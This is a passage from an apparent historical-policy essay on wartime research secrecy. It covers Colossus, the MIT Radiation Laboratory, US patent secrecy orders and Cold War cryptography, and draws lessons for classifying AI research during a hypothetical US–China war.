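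Compartmentalisation also wasted effort inside Britain. *The COLOSSUS* (Randell, 1980), a history based on interviews with the participants, describes a device for aiming anti-aircraft guns by sound that Flowers helped with as war approached. Flowers was cleared to know about radar and could see that it would make the device obsolete, but he was not allowed to tell his colleagues. Later, the engineers who designed the tape reader for Heath Robinson did not know what it was for.

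Newman ran his own section more openly. Its mathematicians met often to discuss the work, and two of them, Jack Good and Donald Michie, experimented with changing a Colossus's connections while it was running. They found that the machine could take over an important job that another section was doing by hand. As at Los Alamos, people who knew the purpose of the work found improvements that the planners had not asked for.

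### Thirty years of official silence

The Lorenz traffic ended with the German surrender, and Newman saw no further use for most of the machines. He proposed keeping two and saving the counters and tape readers from the rest for new computing projects. The head of Bletchley Park, Edward Travis, agreed, and staff dismantled the other eight. The remaining two stayed with Bletchley Park's successor, GCHQ, which in the 1970s also kept its discovery of public-key cryptography secret.

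GCHQ was still using Colossus technology in the early 1960s, according to The Record's *GCHQ celebrates 80th anniversary of world's first digital computer*. Bill Marshall, an engineer who repaired a Colossus that decade, had a few circuit diagrams but no detailed handbook, and his employers did not tell him what the machine was doing. He learned long afterwards that much of the design information had supposedly been destroyed at the end of the war.

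Former staff kept quiet for decades. Anyone who talked risked a secret trial and a very long prison sentence, according to *A Word about Words*, part of a book on Colossus. In the early 1970s the computer scientist Brian Randell wrote to people who had worked on Colossus, and many answered "in very guarded terms", he told Ward (2013) in *The road to uncovering a wartime Colossus*. Randell also asked the prime minister to declassify the machine. The prime minister's office refused, but promised an official history, which would itself be classified. In October 1975 the government released some photographs and a short description, but it kept other details secret until 2000.

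Historians in the meantime treated ENIAC as the first electronic digital computer. Randell found no mention of Colossus in the extensive testimony from a lawsuit over ENIAC's patents, even though the lawyers had every reason to look for earlier machines. Secrecy also made mathematicians repeat work. At Bletchley Park, Alan Turing developed an important statistical method that lets an investigator stop collecting data as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Abraham Wald rediscovered it in the United States and published it as "sequential analysis".

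In September 1945 Flowers and his colleague William Chandler began a six-week tour of American computing laboratories. They visited the Moore School of Electrical Engineering in Philadelphia, where engineers were finishing ENIAC. Flowers and Chandler knew as much as anyone about making thousands of valves work together. Flowers had learned that valves tend to fail when they are switched on, so a machine is much more reliable if it is left running. But the two men could not reveal that they had built such a machine. The Americans had managed without their advice on ENIAC, but were still designing its successor.

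Another often-repeated story is that Flowers applied to the Bank of England for a loan to build another Colossus. The bank supposedly refused because it did not believe such a machine could work, and the Official Secrets Act prevented him from saying that he had already built several. In *Tommy Flowers*, a message to a mailing list for historians of computing, Haigh (2025) calls the story "utterly absurd", partly because a central bank does not make small business loans.

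Flowers does not seem to have wanted to build computers. In *The Design of Colossus* (1983), he recalls that during the war he had no thought of computers in the modern sense. His group at Dollis Hill later received a contract to build one for the National Physical Laboratory, a government research centre, but backed out to work on telephone exchanges. Because of secrecy, he went without recognition for most of his career, and his official reward was £1,000, but there is no good evidence that secrecy stopped him from building another machine.

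### The EDVAC design and the British computers

The United States Army paid for ENIAC, which the Moore School began building in 1943 to calculate the paths of shells. It had about 18,000 valves and could do a much wider range of calculations than Colossus, but its operators had to replug cables to change the program, which could take a day. The army showed it to the press in February 1946.

By then its designers had planned a better machine, EDVAC, which would keep its instructions in the same memory as its data. A user could then load a new program as easily as a new set of numbers. Nearly all later computers have worked this way. John von Neumann, a mathematician who advised the group, described the design in a report dated June 1945, and copies soon reached Britain. In the summer of 1946 the Moore School taught the design in a course of lectures attended by Maurice Wilkes, who ran Cambridge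 University's computing laboratory. The American government was equally willing to publish its wartime radar research.

Newman had become professor of mathematics at Manchester in October 1945, taking Good and another Bletchley Park mathematician, David Rees, with him. He wanted to build a computer and needed money from the Royal Society. He could not mention Colossus in public, but he did not need to, because Patrick Blackett, an influential physicist at Manchester, already knew about the work at Bletchley Park, and Douglas Hartree, whose support Newman wanted, was invited to see the machines. The Royal Society awarded the grant in July 1946, and Newman sent Rees to the Moore School lectures that summer.

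Turing went to the National Physical Laboratory and designed a computer called ACE. His proposal cited von Neumann's report but gave much more detail. ACE too had help from people who knew the secret, including Travis, who promised to support it. The project moved slowly, and in 1948 Turing joined Newman in Manchester.

The engineers who built the Manchester computer, Freddie Williams and Tom Kilburn, came from radar research. Newman explained to them how a stored-program machine worked. On 21 June 1948 their prototype, known as the Baby, became the first electronic computer to run a program from its own memory. Wilkes had his own machine, EDSAC, running at Cambridge by May 1949. A contributor to the forum thread *Colossus* cites this in arguing that Britain kept its momentum despite the secrecy. In 1951 the engineering company Ferranti delivered a commercial version of the Manchester computer.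 Turing's design led to another commercial machine, the DEUCE, which stayed in use until about 1970.

It is hard to say how much these computers owed to Colossus. Copeland writes that Colossus inspired both Newman and Turing, and Randell considers it an important source of British computing's postwar energy. Newman and Turing had seen a machine with well over a thousand valves run reliably when many engineers doubted that one could, and they could act on that knowledge without revealing where it came from. But Wilkes had not been at Bletchley Park, and his computer followed the Baby by less than a year. These computers all started from an openly available American design.

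### Why Britain's computer makers fell behind

In 1951 Britain could compete with the United States in building computers. Its manufacturers lost ground to American companies over the next two decades, when engineers in both countries had access to the stored-program design. Secrecy about Colossus, the 1944 codebreaking machine, does not explain this decline well, because its most useful lessons were common knowledge by then.

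Copeland has nonetheless suggested that if eight Colossus machines had been in public hands from 1945, the internet and the personal computer might have arrived a decade or more earlier. Haigh and Priestley reject this. Flowers had wired the machine to imitate the wheels of one German cipher device, and Newman valued it afterwards mainly for parts. A colleague of Good's showed that a Colossus could multiply, but setting it up to do so took too much plugging to be worthwhile. GCHQ did try to adapt its two machines to more general tasks, with mixed results.

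A better argument that secrecy did harm concerns the engineers. If British companies had known what the Dollis Hill team could do, they might have competed to hire its members. After the war, Chandler and his teammate Allen Coombs built a computer for the Ministry of Supply, while Flowers and Sidney Broadhurst went back to telephones. But Flowers might have turned down an offer. He resisted the use of computers in telephone exchanges for much of his later career, and he left the Post Office in 1964 after a dispute over exchange design, according to Grace's Guide, an encyclopedia of British industry.

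The other explanations concern what happened after people could build computers. One is that American companies had richer customers. During the war the American army's codebreaking service alone used nearly 400 IBM punched-card machines, while Bletchley Park's punched-card operation was fairly small. The British Tabulating Machine Company, which built Britain's machines for breaking Enigma, used technology from IBM's forerunner under a licence that covered sales in the British Empire. IBM therefore had a much larger home market before either company sold a computer.

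American military purchasing is a useful comparison because some of it was also secret. After the war, a group that included several naval codebreaking engineers founded Engineering Research Associates. Under a navy contract, the company built a computer called Atlas for intelligence work, delivered it in 1950, and then sold a commercial version, the ERA 1101. Secrecy about codebreaking did not prevent this. The company had a government customer that kept buying machines and let it sell the design to others. The Dollis Hill team had no such customer after 1945, and the Post Office wanted its engineers back on the telephone network.

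Peacetime management also changed how the engineers worked. During the war, Coombs had grown used to sending new circuits straight into production. When he suggested doing the same afterwards, his superiors expected a trial version first. The historian Mar Hicks blames labour policy, arguing in *Programmed Inequality* (2017) that Britain lost its lead in computing by pushing women out of technical jobs. Women had operated the Colossus machines and wired many of their parts. Reid (2007), in a thesis on the postwar industry, examines how the belief that America was a threat affected the people trying to build computers in Britain.

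Several of these causes operated at once in a single country, so the British case does not reveal how much secrecy contributed. The timing and the example of Engineering Research Associates suggest that it contributed little. The claim that Britain lost its computer industry because of secrecy therefore looks weak, although secrecy clearly deprived Flowers of his reputation and led other researchers to repeat some work.

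Britain recovered from its secrecy partly because the United States was more open. Newman could not publish anything about Colossus, but he could read von Neumann's report and send a colleague to Philadelphia. If Washington and Beijing both classified AI research during a war, scientists in each country would lose that kind of help from the other. They would have to rely on papers published before the war, colleagues who had worked elsewhere, and any third-country labs that kept publishing.

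## The MIT Radiation Laboratory, patent secrecy and the release of wartime research

Britain kept Colossus secret for thirty years, but the United States published much of its wartime radar research within a few years of victory. A large part of that research came from the Radiation Laboratory, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran for the government from 1940 to 1945. In those years the American patent office also ordered thousands of inventors, many of them not working on any government project, to keep their inventions secret. Those orders left records detailed enough for an economist to estimate the harm they did, which is hard to do for the secrecy around Colossus or the atomic bomb.

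### The magnetron and the laboratory it started

Radar finds an object by sending out short pulses of radio waves and timing the echo. The sets of the late 1930s used long wavelengths, so they needed large aerials. Microwaves, with a wavelength of around 10 centimetres, would give a narrower beam from an aerial small enough for an aircraft, but nobody could generate them with enough power. The best American tube produced about one watt at that wavelength. In February 1940 John Randall and Harry Boot, physicists at the University of Birmingham, built the cavity magnetron, which generated kilowatts.

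The Americans knew nothing about it. Each country had guarded its radar so closely that none knew how far the others had got. Karl Compton, MIT's president, recalls in *Index* (Henney, 1953), the last volume of the laboratory's published work, that even generals could not go near the radar at army exercises in 1940 unless they had direct business with it. *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015), a study released by the Pentagon, attributes America's slow start partly to compartmentalised research that nobody directed from the centre. It says Germany had too many competing agencies that communicated badly.

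In September 1940 a British mission led by the scientist Henry Tizard brought a magnetron to Washington, with permission to trade any British secret for American ones. The American army and navy expected to learn little. When the two sides compared their older radar sets, they found that a British model and an American naval model used the same frequency and shared their main features, so the two countries had separately developed much the same thing. The magnetron had no American equivalent, and it gave about 15 kilowatts in tests at Bell Labs. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the visitors and an American committee on microwaves planned a joint programme over the next three weeks.

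The committee belonged to a new government body that became part of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), under Vannevar Bush, in 1941. OSRD contracted most of its research to universities and companies. The economists Gross and Sampat use radar, atomic fission, penicillin and malaria as examples of how its approach varied between programmes. For radar, it funded one large central laboratory.

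About 15 physicists, most of whom had never heard of microwaves, met at MIT in November 1940. They called their laboratory the Radiation Laboratory so that outsiders would think it did nuclear physics, which most people did not yet associate with weapons. By January they had a crude radar set running on a roof, and in March they flew one in a bomber.

The laboratory nearly lost its staff that spring. The scientists were on one-year leave, their universities wanted to know whether they were coming back, and Congress had not yet voted the money for a second year. MIT and John D. Rockefeller Jr. each guaranteed half a million dollars in salaries. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the laboratory had more than 400 staff, and by August 1945 it had nearly 4,000.

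Lee DuBridge, the laboratory's director, counts about 100 radar models that it had wholly or partly completed by then. Manufacturers had delivered more than $1.5 billion worth of equipment that started in the laboratory and had orders for another $1 billion. MIT's research contracts with OSRD, nearly all of them for radar, came to $106.8 million, about a twentieth of the cost of the Manhattan Project.

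### Sharing inside the secret

Some groups at the laboratory developed components, such as magnetrons, aerials and receivers, and others combined them into complete radar sets. The groups kept in close contact, and scientists who took new equipment to the front reported its faults to its designers. DuBridge thought this cooperation had multiplied the laboratory's effectiveness "manyfold". As its director he was likely to view it favorably, but a test in June 1941 supports him. An American physicist took one of the laboratory's early sets to England to compare it with a British one. The American transmitter was more powerful and the British receiver was better, and a set that combined the two outperformed both original sets.

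As the exchange grew, scientists from Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand worked at MIT for months at a time, and in 1943 the laboratory opened a branch beside Britain's main radar establishment. The big electrical manufacturers also had groups of engineers at MIT. Bell Labs improved the magnetron and put early designs into production. Hundreds of other companies had to learn techniques that had not existed in 1940. One of them, a maker of car locks, ended up producing the metal pipes that carry microwaves.

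This pooling was on a much larger scale than Groves allowed between the sites of the Manhattan Project. Its drawback was that urgent military work tended to crowd out longer-term research, which DuBridge admits was always a struggle to protect. To protect research on the shortest wavelengths, OSRD used a second laboratory at Columbia University, which it deliberately shielded from the pressure to deliver equipment.

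Secrecy towards Germany gave the Allies a temporary military advantage. In early 1943 German submarines carried receivers that warned them of aircraft using the older radar but could not detect the 10-centimetre waves of the magnetron radar. Using the magnetron over enemy territory risked its capture, and the Germans recovered one that February from a British bomber that crashed near Rotterdam. The research sped up mainly because Britain shared the magnetron with the United States.

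### Twenty-eight volumes and two executive orders

In the autumn of 1944, Isidor Rabi, the laboratory's associate director, proposed publishing its results. He worried that otherwise only Bell Labs would know the whole technology. Fighting in Europe that winter delayed the plan, but an Office of Publications was at work inside the laboratory by June 1945.

Louis Ridenour, editor-in-chief of the Radiation Laboratory Series, describes in Henney's volume how the books were produced. The laboratory closed at the end of 1945, so OSRD set aside $500,000 to keep the writers together for another six months. They needed about 75 typists, 100 draftsmen and a ton and a half of paper. Some physicists put off fellowships, professorships or industrial jobs to stay, and many finished their chapters unpaid in their spare time. A British official joined the editors to make sure the books covered British work,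 and Bell Labs checked the manuscripts for mistakes.

A committee of army, navy and air force officers reviewed the outlines before the authors had written much. It either struck out doubtful items or decided that the material was no longer secret, and it later checked the manuscripts against those decisions. Ridenour says this avoided most of the usual trouble with security clearance. McGraw-Hill published the 28 volumes of the Radiation Laboratory Series between 1947 and 1953. It paid the authors' royalties to the Treasury, which had received $132,367 by January 1953, and agreed to give up its copyright on each volume after ten years.

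The White House had meanwhile begun a wider release. *Executive Order 9568* (Truman, 1945) set up a procedure for publishing scientific information that the government had withheld for military reasons, so that it would be of "maximum benefit to the public". Truman signed it on 8 June, a month after Germany surrendered and while the war with Japan continued. A civilian official, the Director of War Mobilization and Reconversion, would recommend what to release, with advice from a board. The New York Times (1945) reported that the secretaries of war and the navy could veto any release. In August, Truman extended the procedure, including the military veto, to scientific and industrial information captured from the enemy.

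The release was incomplete. Bush notes in the same 1953 volume that OSRD's summary technical reports were still available only to authorised people, and the laboratory's official history had not found a publisher. But the Series gave engineers who had never worked on radar a detailed account of how to build it. Bush particularly wanted such records to include failures, so that nobody would repeat them.

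### What the physicists did next

The laboratory's scientists had come from 69 universities and colleges. Most went back to academic posts or into industry, and unlike Flowers and his colleagues, they could talk about what they had learned.

Edward Purcell, Henry Torrey and Robert Pound had all worked on radar at MIT, and each wrote or co-wrote a volume in the Series. The nuclei of some atoms behave like tiny magnets, and in a magnetic field they absorb radio waves of a specific frequency. In December 1945, using a borrowed magnet and the kind of sensitive receiver they knew from radar, the three detected this effect, called nuclear magnetic resonance, in paraffin wax. Felix Bloch, who had spent part of the war at a sister laboratory that worked on jamming enemy radar, detected it independently at Stanford within weeks. Chemists now use it to work out the structure of molecules, and hospitals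 use it for MRI scans.

Another line of research began when radar at wavelengths slightly over one centimetre had a disappointing range because water vapour in the air absorbed the signal. Other molecules absorb microwaves at wavelengths of their own, which makes it possible to identify and study them. Charles Townes, who had designed radar at Bell Labs, turned to ammonia after the war, and in 1954 he and two colleagues at Columbia used it to build the maser, the forerunner of the laser. Willis Lamb and Robert Retherford used microwaves at Columbia's wartime radar laboratory in 1947 to find a tiny error in the accepted theory of the hydrogen atom, and theorists had to rework their account of how light and matter interact.

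These scientists had all learned microwave techniques in the secret programme or in laboratories that worked with it. Purcell's group made its discovery before any volume of the Series was published. The early breakthroughs therefore depended more on scientists being free to go home and use what they knew than on the books. The books mattered more for the thousands of engineers who had not taken part in the wartime work.

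### What secrecy orders did to inventors

On 1 July 1940 Congress let the patent office order any applicant to keep an invention secret if disclosure might harm public safety or defence. From 1941 an inventor who disobeyed could go to prison for two years. Inventors could not appeal. Gross (2022) estimates in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* that the office issued about 11,200 of these orders during the war, or one for every 25 patent applications. Between 2005 and 2015 the rate was about one in 5,000.

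Secrecy orders were easy to impose and hard to lift. Examiners passed any application that looked relevant to defence to reviewers from four government agencies. Any one agency could have an invention made secret, but all four had to agree before the patent office would release it. An official wrote in 1945 that their natural tendency was to "play it safe". Among radar patents filed between 1939 and 1945 and eventually granted, 38% had been under a secrecy order, and the share reached 61% in the peak year. The orders also heavily affected synthetic rubber and fuel production, which had obvious civilian markets.

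At a meeting on 30 August 1945, officials gave the agencies 90 days to list the inventions they wanted to keep secret. On 30 November the patent office cancelled all the other secrecy orders at once. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year, most of them on nuclear energy. Two applications for cryptographic inventions stayed secret until 2000. Secrecy orders against private cryptographers caused a public dispute in 1978.

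This mass cancellation helps separate the effect of secrecy from the importance of the inventions. Patent examiners cite earlier patents that a new application resembles, so citations roughly measure how much related invention followed. Officials chose important inventions for secrecy, and the secret patents went on to receive more citations than ordinary ones, so a direct comparison would make secrecy look beneficial. Gross instead compares inventions by how long they could be kept secret. An invention filed in July 1940 could stay secret for more than five years, while one filed in June 1945 came out within about five months. If secrecy discourages later work, the early secret patents should have received fewer citations, relative to ordinary patents of the same year and type, than the late ones did.

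Gross finds this for inventors who had no OSRD contract. The secret patents filed in 1940 were about 6.5 percentage points less likely than comparable ones ever to be cited. By 1945 the difference had shifted by about 13 points in favour of the secret patents, roughly as one would expect of important inventions held back only briefly. Inventions that officials considered for secrecy but did not make secret showed no such pattern.

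Gross finds a similar result using new technical words in patent titles. Words from patents that were kept secret for a long time appeared less often in the titles of later patents, although fewer than a hundred of the words came from secret patents.

The loss was limited. Secret patents were less likely to receive a first or second citation, but Gross detects no difference in their chance of receiving many, so the most influential inventions may have found followers anyway. The gap was largest among patents filed three or four years after the secret one and then faded, which suggests that a few years of follow-on work were lost but the inventions were not permanently forgotten. Gross detects no loss for patents by OSRD contractors.

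Gross also compares how often companies patented in each field before and after the war. A company whose wartime applications in a field had all become secret was 27 percentage points less likely to patent there in 1946–50 than one with hardly any secret applications. The figure was 40 points for companies without an OSRD contract and 67 points for those with fewer than 20 patents before 1940. The effect partly lasted until 1960. Some companies may have kept inventing without applying for patents. Gross thinks this is not the main explanation, because large companies, which can switch to trade secrets more easily, reduced their patenting less.

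Secrecy also kept products off the market, at least in one case. Gross took 572 new chemical terms from the titles of wartime patents and looked for them in the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared there. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogues, but by 1949 the two groups did not differ significantly. Customers may still have been able to buy a substitute from another company.

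The secrecy orders seem to have achieved their purpose. Technical words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents became noticeably more common in other patents and in books only from 1945. This is evidence of what the public could read, but not much evidence of what foreign spies knew.

### Why funding and secrecy had opposite effects

The war also left parts of American industry much more inventive. In *America, Jump-started* (2023), Gross and Sampat compare counties by the share of their wartime patents in each technology that came from OSRD contracts. Counties with a larger share went on to patent more in the same technologies and gained more high-technology companies and jobs. These effects lasted until at least the 1970s. OSRD funded strong laboratories, so the comparison is convincing only if those counties were not already pulling ahead before the war.

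The two studies are consistent because the harms and benefits fell largely on different people. A contractor under a secrecy order had government money, a military customer and colleagues cleared to discuss the work, and could ask permission to show an invention to suppliers. A small radio company under the same kind of order but outside the programme had none of these advantages. It could not sell its invention, describe it to anyone or find out what MIT was doing with the same idea, though it could offer the invention to the government and hope for payment later.

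The contractors' patents may also have recovered better because OSRD published so much of the surrounding research after the war, though Gross's figures cannot separate this effect from the advantages contractors had during the war. For AI, the comparison suggests that a wartime project would do little harm to the companies and universities inside it, at least while it lasted, and that the researchers most at risk would be those the government ordered to keep their work secret but did not recruit.

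Prompt release probably kept the damage small. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war, although Gross warns that there is no clean comparison group for the economy as a whole. Nobody knows how much follow-on invention would have fallen if the orders had stayed in force for ten or twenty years.

### What a quick release of AI research would need

Whether wartime AI research was released afterward would depend largely on how the war ended. In 1945 the United States had defeated and occupied its enemies, so it no longer had to worry that they would use published radar research against it. A war between the United States and China would probably leave both governments in place and still hostile. Their officials would then treat AI more as the United States treated nuclear physics, which it kept secret because of the Soviet Union.

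The government would also need the right to publish. OSRD's contract with MIT gave the government ownership of the laboratory's inventions. A wartime AI project would start with methods that belong to several competing companies, and each would object to sharing its own with rivals and their customers. If the government cancelled its secrecy rules after the war, the companies could publish, but they could also go back to keeping trade secrets as they do now. Rabi's worry about Bell Labs would apply to every company in the project. To prevent this, the government would have to write a publication requirement into the contracts at the start, when it has the most to offer in return.

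The amount of research released also depends on the rule for lifting secrecy. There were few releases during the war, when officials had to argue for each one, but thousands followed at once when agencies had to ask for exceptions by a deadline. A law that classified AI research for the length of a war could include a similar deadline. The agencies would still need a way to separate dangerous results from useful ones, which would be harder with training methods than it was for Ridenour's committee with the outline of a radar textbook.

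Researchers would have to write down their results before the staff left. Typing would be much easier than in 1946, but they would still have to spend months explaining old experiments when they could be starting new jobs.

Even a release as fast as the one after 1945 might come too late to help much. The principles of microwave circuits changed slowly, so a volume published in 1948 was still useful. If AI kept advancing as fast as it did in 2026, methods kept secret through a five-year war would be mostly obsolete by the time they were published.

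## Cryptography: secret and open research side by side

After 1945 the United States and Britain published their radar research but kept their work on codes secret. Few people outside government did serious research on cryptography until the 1970s, when universities and companies took up some of the problems that government agencies were already working on in secret. Both sides dated their papers, and some of the secret ones are now public, so anyone can calculate how far ahead the secret researchers were.

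### One discovery, made twice

Public-key cryptography lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. In the 1960s armies had to distribute huge numbers of keys, and cryptographers assumed this was unavoidable. James Ellis of GCHQ, the British codebreaking agency, assumed so too until he read a wartime report from Bell Telephone. Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that the report's unknown author proposed protecting a phone call by having the listener add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the listener could subtract the noise he had added.

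In bed one night, Ellis proved in a few minutes that something similar was possible with enciphered messages. He circulated the proof inside GCHQ in January 1970. It relied on look-up tables far too large to build. Ellis, who considered himself weak in number theory, left it to others to find a practical method.

Clifford Cocks found a method of public-key encryption in November 1973. It relied on two large prime numbers being easy to multiply, while nobody then knew a fast way to recover them from the product. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT described nearly the same method in April 1977, and it became known as RSA.

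A small example shows how RSA works. The receiver chooses the primes 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, along with an exponent, 3. To send the message 4, the sender raises it to the third power, which gives 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the original message. The receiver found the 7 by calculating (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 and looking for a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and then divided by 20. An eavesdropper who cannot split 33 into its primes cannot calculate the 20. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long.

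Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, devised a way for two people to exchange one number each and then calculate the same secret key. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the same idea in November 1976. They had proposed public-key cryptography at a conference in New York that June, without knowing about GCHQ's work.

By the dates in Ellis's reference list, GCHQ had the basic idea six years and five months before anyone presented it openly. It had a working system three years and four months before the MIT memo, but Williamson's paper on key exchange came only three months before Diffie and Hellman's. The three-month gap understates GCHQ's lead, because Williamson wrote up his method long after he thought of it. The Aperiodical reports that GCHQ's director later published two of the original 1970 papers, so the date of the basic idea does not depend on Ellis's memory.

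The open researchers started later but moved faster. GCHQ took three years and ten months to get from Ellis's proof to Cocks's working system, while open researchers took ten months to get from Diffie and Hellman's conference paper to RSA. Cocks was a number theorist who had only just joined GCHQ, and by his own later account he solved the problem in an evening. Much of the delay may have been the wait for someone with the right training to hear about the problem. Diffie and Hellman's paper reached such people at once. This one comparison is weak evidence about secrecy in general, but one would expect compartmentalisation to cause this kind of delay.

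It is unclear how much GCHQ used the discovery. Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret* reports that the agency hesitated because it was unsure the method was foolproof. Ellis deliberately left applications out of his history, so some may remain secret. The public got nothing from GCHQ's lead. The NSA's profile, *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, credits Diffie and Hellman with the ideas behind most of the security protocols regularly used on the internet. They also introduced digital signatures, which let a reader check who wrote a message. Ellis's history describes no GCHQ equivalent.

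According to Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (1998), GCHQ revealed its work in December 1997, a few days after Ellis died. Times Higher Education reported in *Going to war over prime numbers* that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention.

### A secret built into a public standard

Secret research's longest known lead over open research involved a method of attacking ciphers. In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to protect the messages between cash machines and its central computer. IBM's design became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the American government adopted in 1977. The National Security Agency (NSA), America's codebreaking agency, gave IBM technical advice. The government published the whole algorithm but not the reasons for its design.

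One of those reasons was a technique now called differential cryptanalysis. Coppersmith, a member of the design team, explains it in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). An attacker takes two messages that differ in known places and gets the target machine to encrypt both. Like the Lorenz machine, DES adds the key's digits to the message's, so the key changes both messages in the same way and cancels out when the attacker compares them. The attacker can then follow the difference between the messages without knowing the key.

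DES makes this difficult by passing the digits sixteen times through small look-up tables called S-boxes. But the tables are partly predictable. For one particular difference going into the first S-box, only eight of the sixteen possible differences can come out, and one of them comes out for eight of the 32 possible pairs of inputs. An attacker who combines enough likely steps can predict the difference at the end. When a pair of messages produces the predicted difference, the attacker can work out some digits of the key.

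IBM's team chose the S-box tables so that no such step would succeed more than a quarter of the time. It also arranged the connections so that an attacker had to get through an average of at least 1.6 S-boxes per round. Over the twelve rounds that matter in the best attack, that comes to about nineteen steps. If each step succeeded a quarter of the time, all nineteen would succeed in roughly one of every 275 billion tries, and the real attack succeeds less often than that.

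Biham and Shamir published the method in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (1990), after two years of work at the Weizmann Institute in Israel. They could break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. Against the full sixteen rounds, their improved attack needed about 160 trillion messages of the attacker's choosing, which made it useless in practice. IBM had known the technique by 1974, but Coppersmith disclosed this only shortly before Biham and Shamir's book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, went to press.

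| Finding | In secret | In the open | Secret lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared key is possible | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| A working system using prime numbers | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Key exchange | August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months, probably more |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | July 1990 | About 16 years |

After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept quiet for fear, according to Coppersmith, that publishing the design criteria would reveal the technique and weaken America's advantage over other countries in cryptography. That advantage was probably real. The Japanese telephone company NTT proposed a cipher called FEAL, and in 1988 a researcher broke its four-round version using some of the same ideas. NTT might have designed a stronger cipher if it had known what IBM knew.

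The secret reasoning behind the design of DES protected its users without their knowledge. The secrecy also led many people to assume that the government was hiding a deliberate weakness. About twenty years later, a member of the design team explained in print that the undisclosed reasons for the design had made the cipher stronger.

The table cannot show how long secret leads usually last, because it includes only discoveries that outsiders made again and insiders later admitted to. A finding that the NSA made in 1975 and still keeps secret would have a lead of more than fifty years but would be missing from the table. The large difference between the rows probably also reflects how many outsiders were working on each problem. Few academics were trying to break ciphers of this type in the 1970s.

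### Letters, secrecy orders and voluntary review

Since 1954 American law had treated cryptography as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee writing as a private citizen, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that its members might break this law by publishing or presenting cryptographic research. MIT left thousands of requests for the RSA memo unanswered for months while its lawyers considered the question, then mailed the copies. Hellman's group presented its work at a Cornell symposium that October, although Hellman, on a university lawyer's advice, spoke in place of two students.

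The next year the government tried secrecy orders. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received one for a cipher device, and the inventor Carl Nicolai received one for a voice scrambler for ordinary radio users. Both men went to the press. The government withdrew Davida's order within about two months and Nicolai's that autumn. Unlike most recipients of wartime secrecy orders, Davida had a university that was willing to protest publicly, and he had no contract with the agency that wanted his work kept secret.

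Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then asked for a dialogue with the universities. In 1981 a study group that included academics and the NSA's lawyer recommended that authors send papers on cryptography to the agency before publication. The NSA could ask for changes, but authors were free to refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

This system was close to the one Gregory Breit set up for nuclear physics in 1940, but the war in Europe had persuaded nearly all the physicists to take part. In 1989 the NSA objected to a paper by Ralph Merkle on new ciphers, and his employer, Xerox, agreed not to publish it. An outside reviewer gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer, who posted it on the internet, so one person's disagreement was enough to defeat the review.

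### Export limits and the courts

The government restricted products more successfully than papers. In the 1990s American companies could generally export mass-market encryption software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about a trillion keys. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, found one such key in eight days by trying keys on about 120 workstations. American companies had to sell weak encryption to everyone or write a separate version for export, while foreign competitors could sell stronger encryption.

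Officials let a book of encryption source code leave the country but required a licence to export the same code on a disk. Supporters of PGP, a free encryption program, printed its code as books, shipped them to Europe and scanned the pages to rebuild the program.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle with a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he would need to register as an arms dealer and get a licence. He sued, and in 1996 a federal court in California ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. An appeals court agreed in 1999 but then withdrew its ruling so that the case could be reheard. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to teach and post encryption code without a licence, lost at first, but in April 2000 another appeals court held that source code is protected speech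 and sent his case back to the lower court. Both cases concerned code that programmers read, so they leave open whether model weights count as speech.

Commercial demand probably did more than these rulings to end the controls, though the courts did put the government under pressure. People often credit the rulings, but the dates do not fit very well. When the Clinton administration removed most limits on exporting retail and open-source encryption in January 2000, it had not finally lost the Bernstein case, and the Junger ruling was still three months away. Banks and online shops needed strong encryption, and their customers were in many countries. The rule the NSA was defending cost American companies sales and no longer did much to keep encryption from anyone.

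The weak versions stayed in use long after the rule ended. In 2015 researchers found that many web servers still accepted the short export-era keys, and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them.

### What a war would have changed

A war in 1977 would have made cryptography research much easier to control. The patent office could have kept its secrecy orders in force throughout the war. The Navy and the National Science Foundation had helped to pay for RSA, so the government would have had a claim on the work, and it could have recruited the three inventors. Judges would probably have been more sympathetic to the government. Even the court that ruled for Junger accepted that national security can outweigh the protection of speech. Most importantly, more researchers would have agreed not to publish, as nuclear physicists did in 1940.

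But American law did not apply to Biham and Shamir in Israel or the engineers at NTT. In 2000, after an open competition, the United States chose a cipher by two Belgians to succeed DES. A wartime ban would have removed American papers from a field in which foreign researchers were increasingly able to make progress without them.

A war would not have removed the commercial demand for encryption either, since banks need it even more when an enemy is trying to rob or disrupt them. The government could have met that demand as it did with DES, by issuing a strong algorithm and hiding the reasons for its design. A war beginning in 1977 would therefore probably have delayed public-key cryptography in America by some years, but one beginning in 1995 would have come after the main ideas were already in textbooks.

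### Two kinds of disclosure in late 2026

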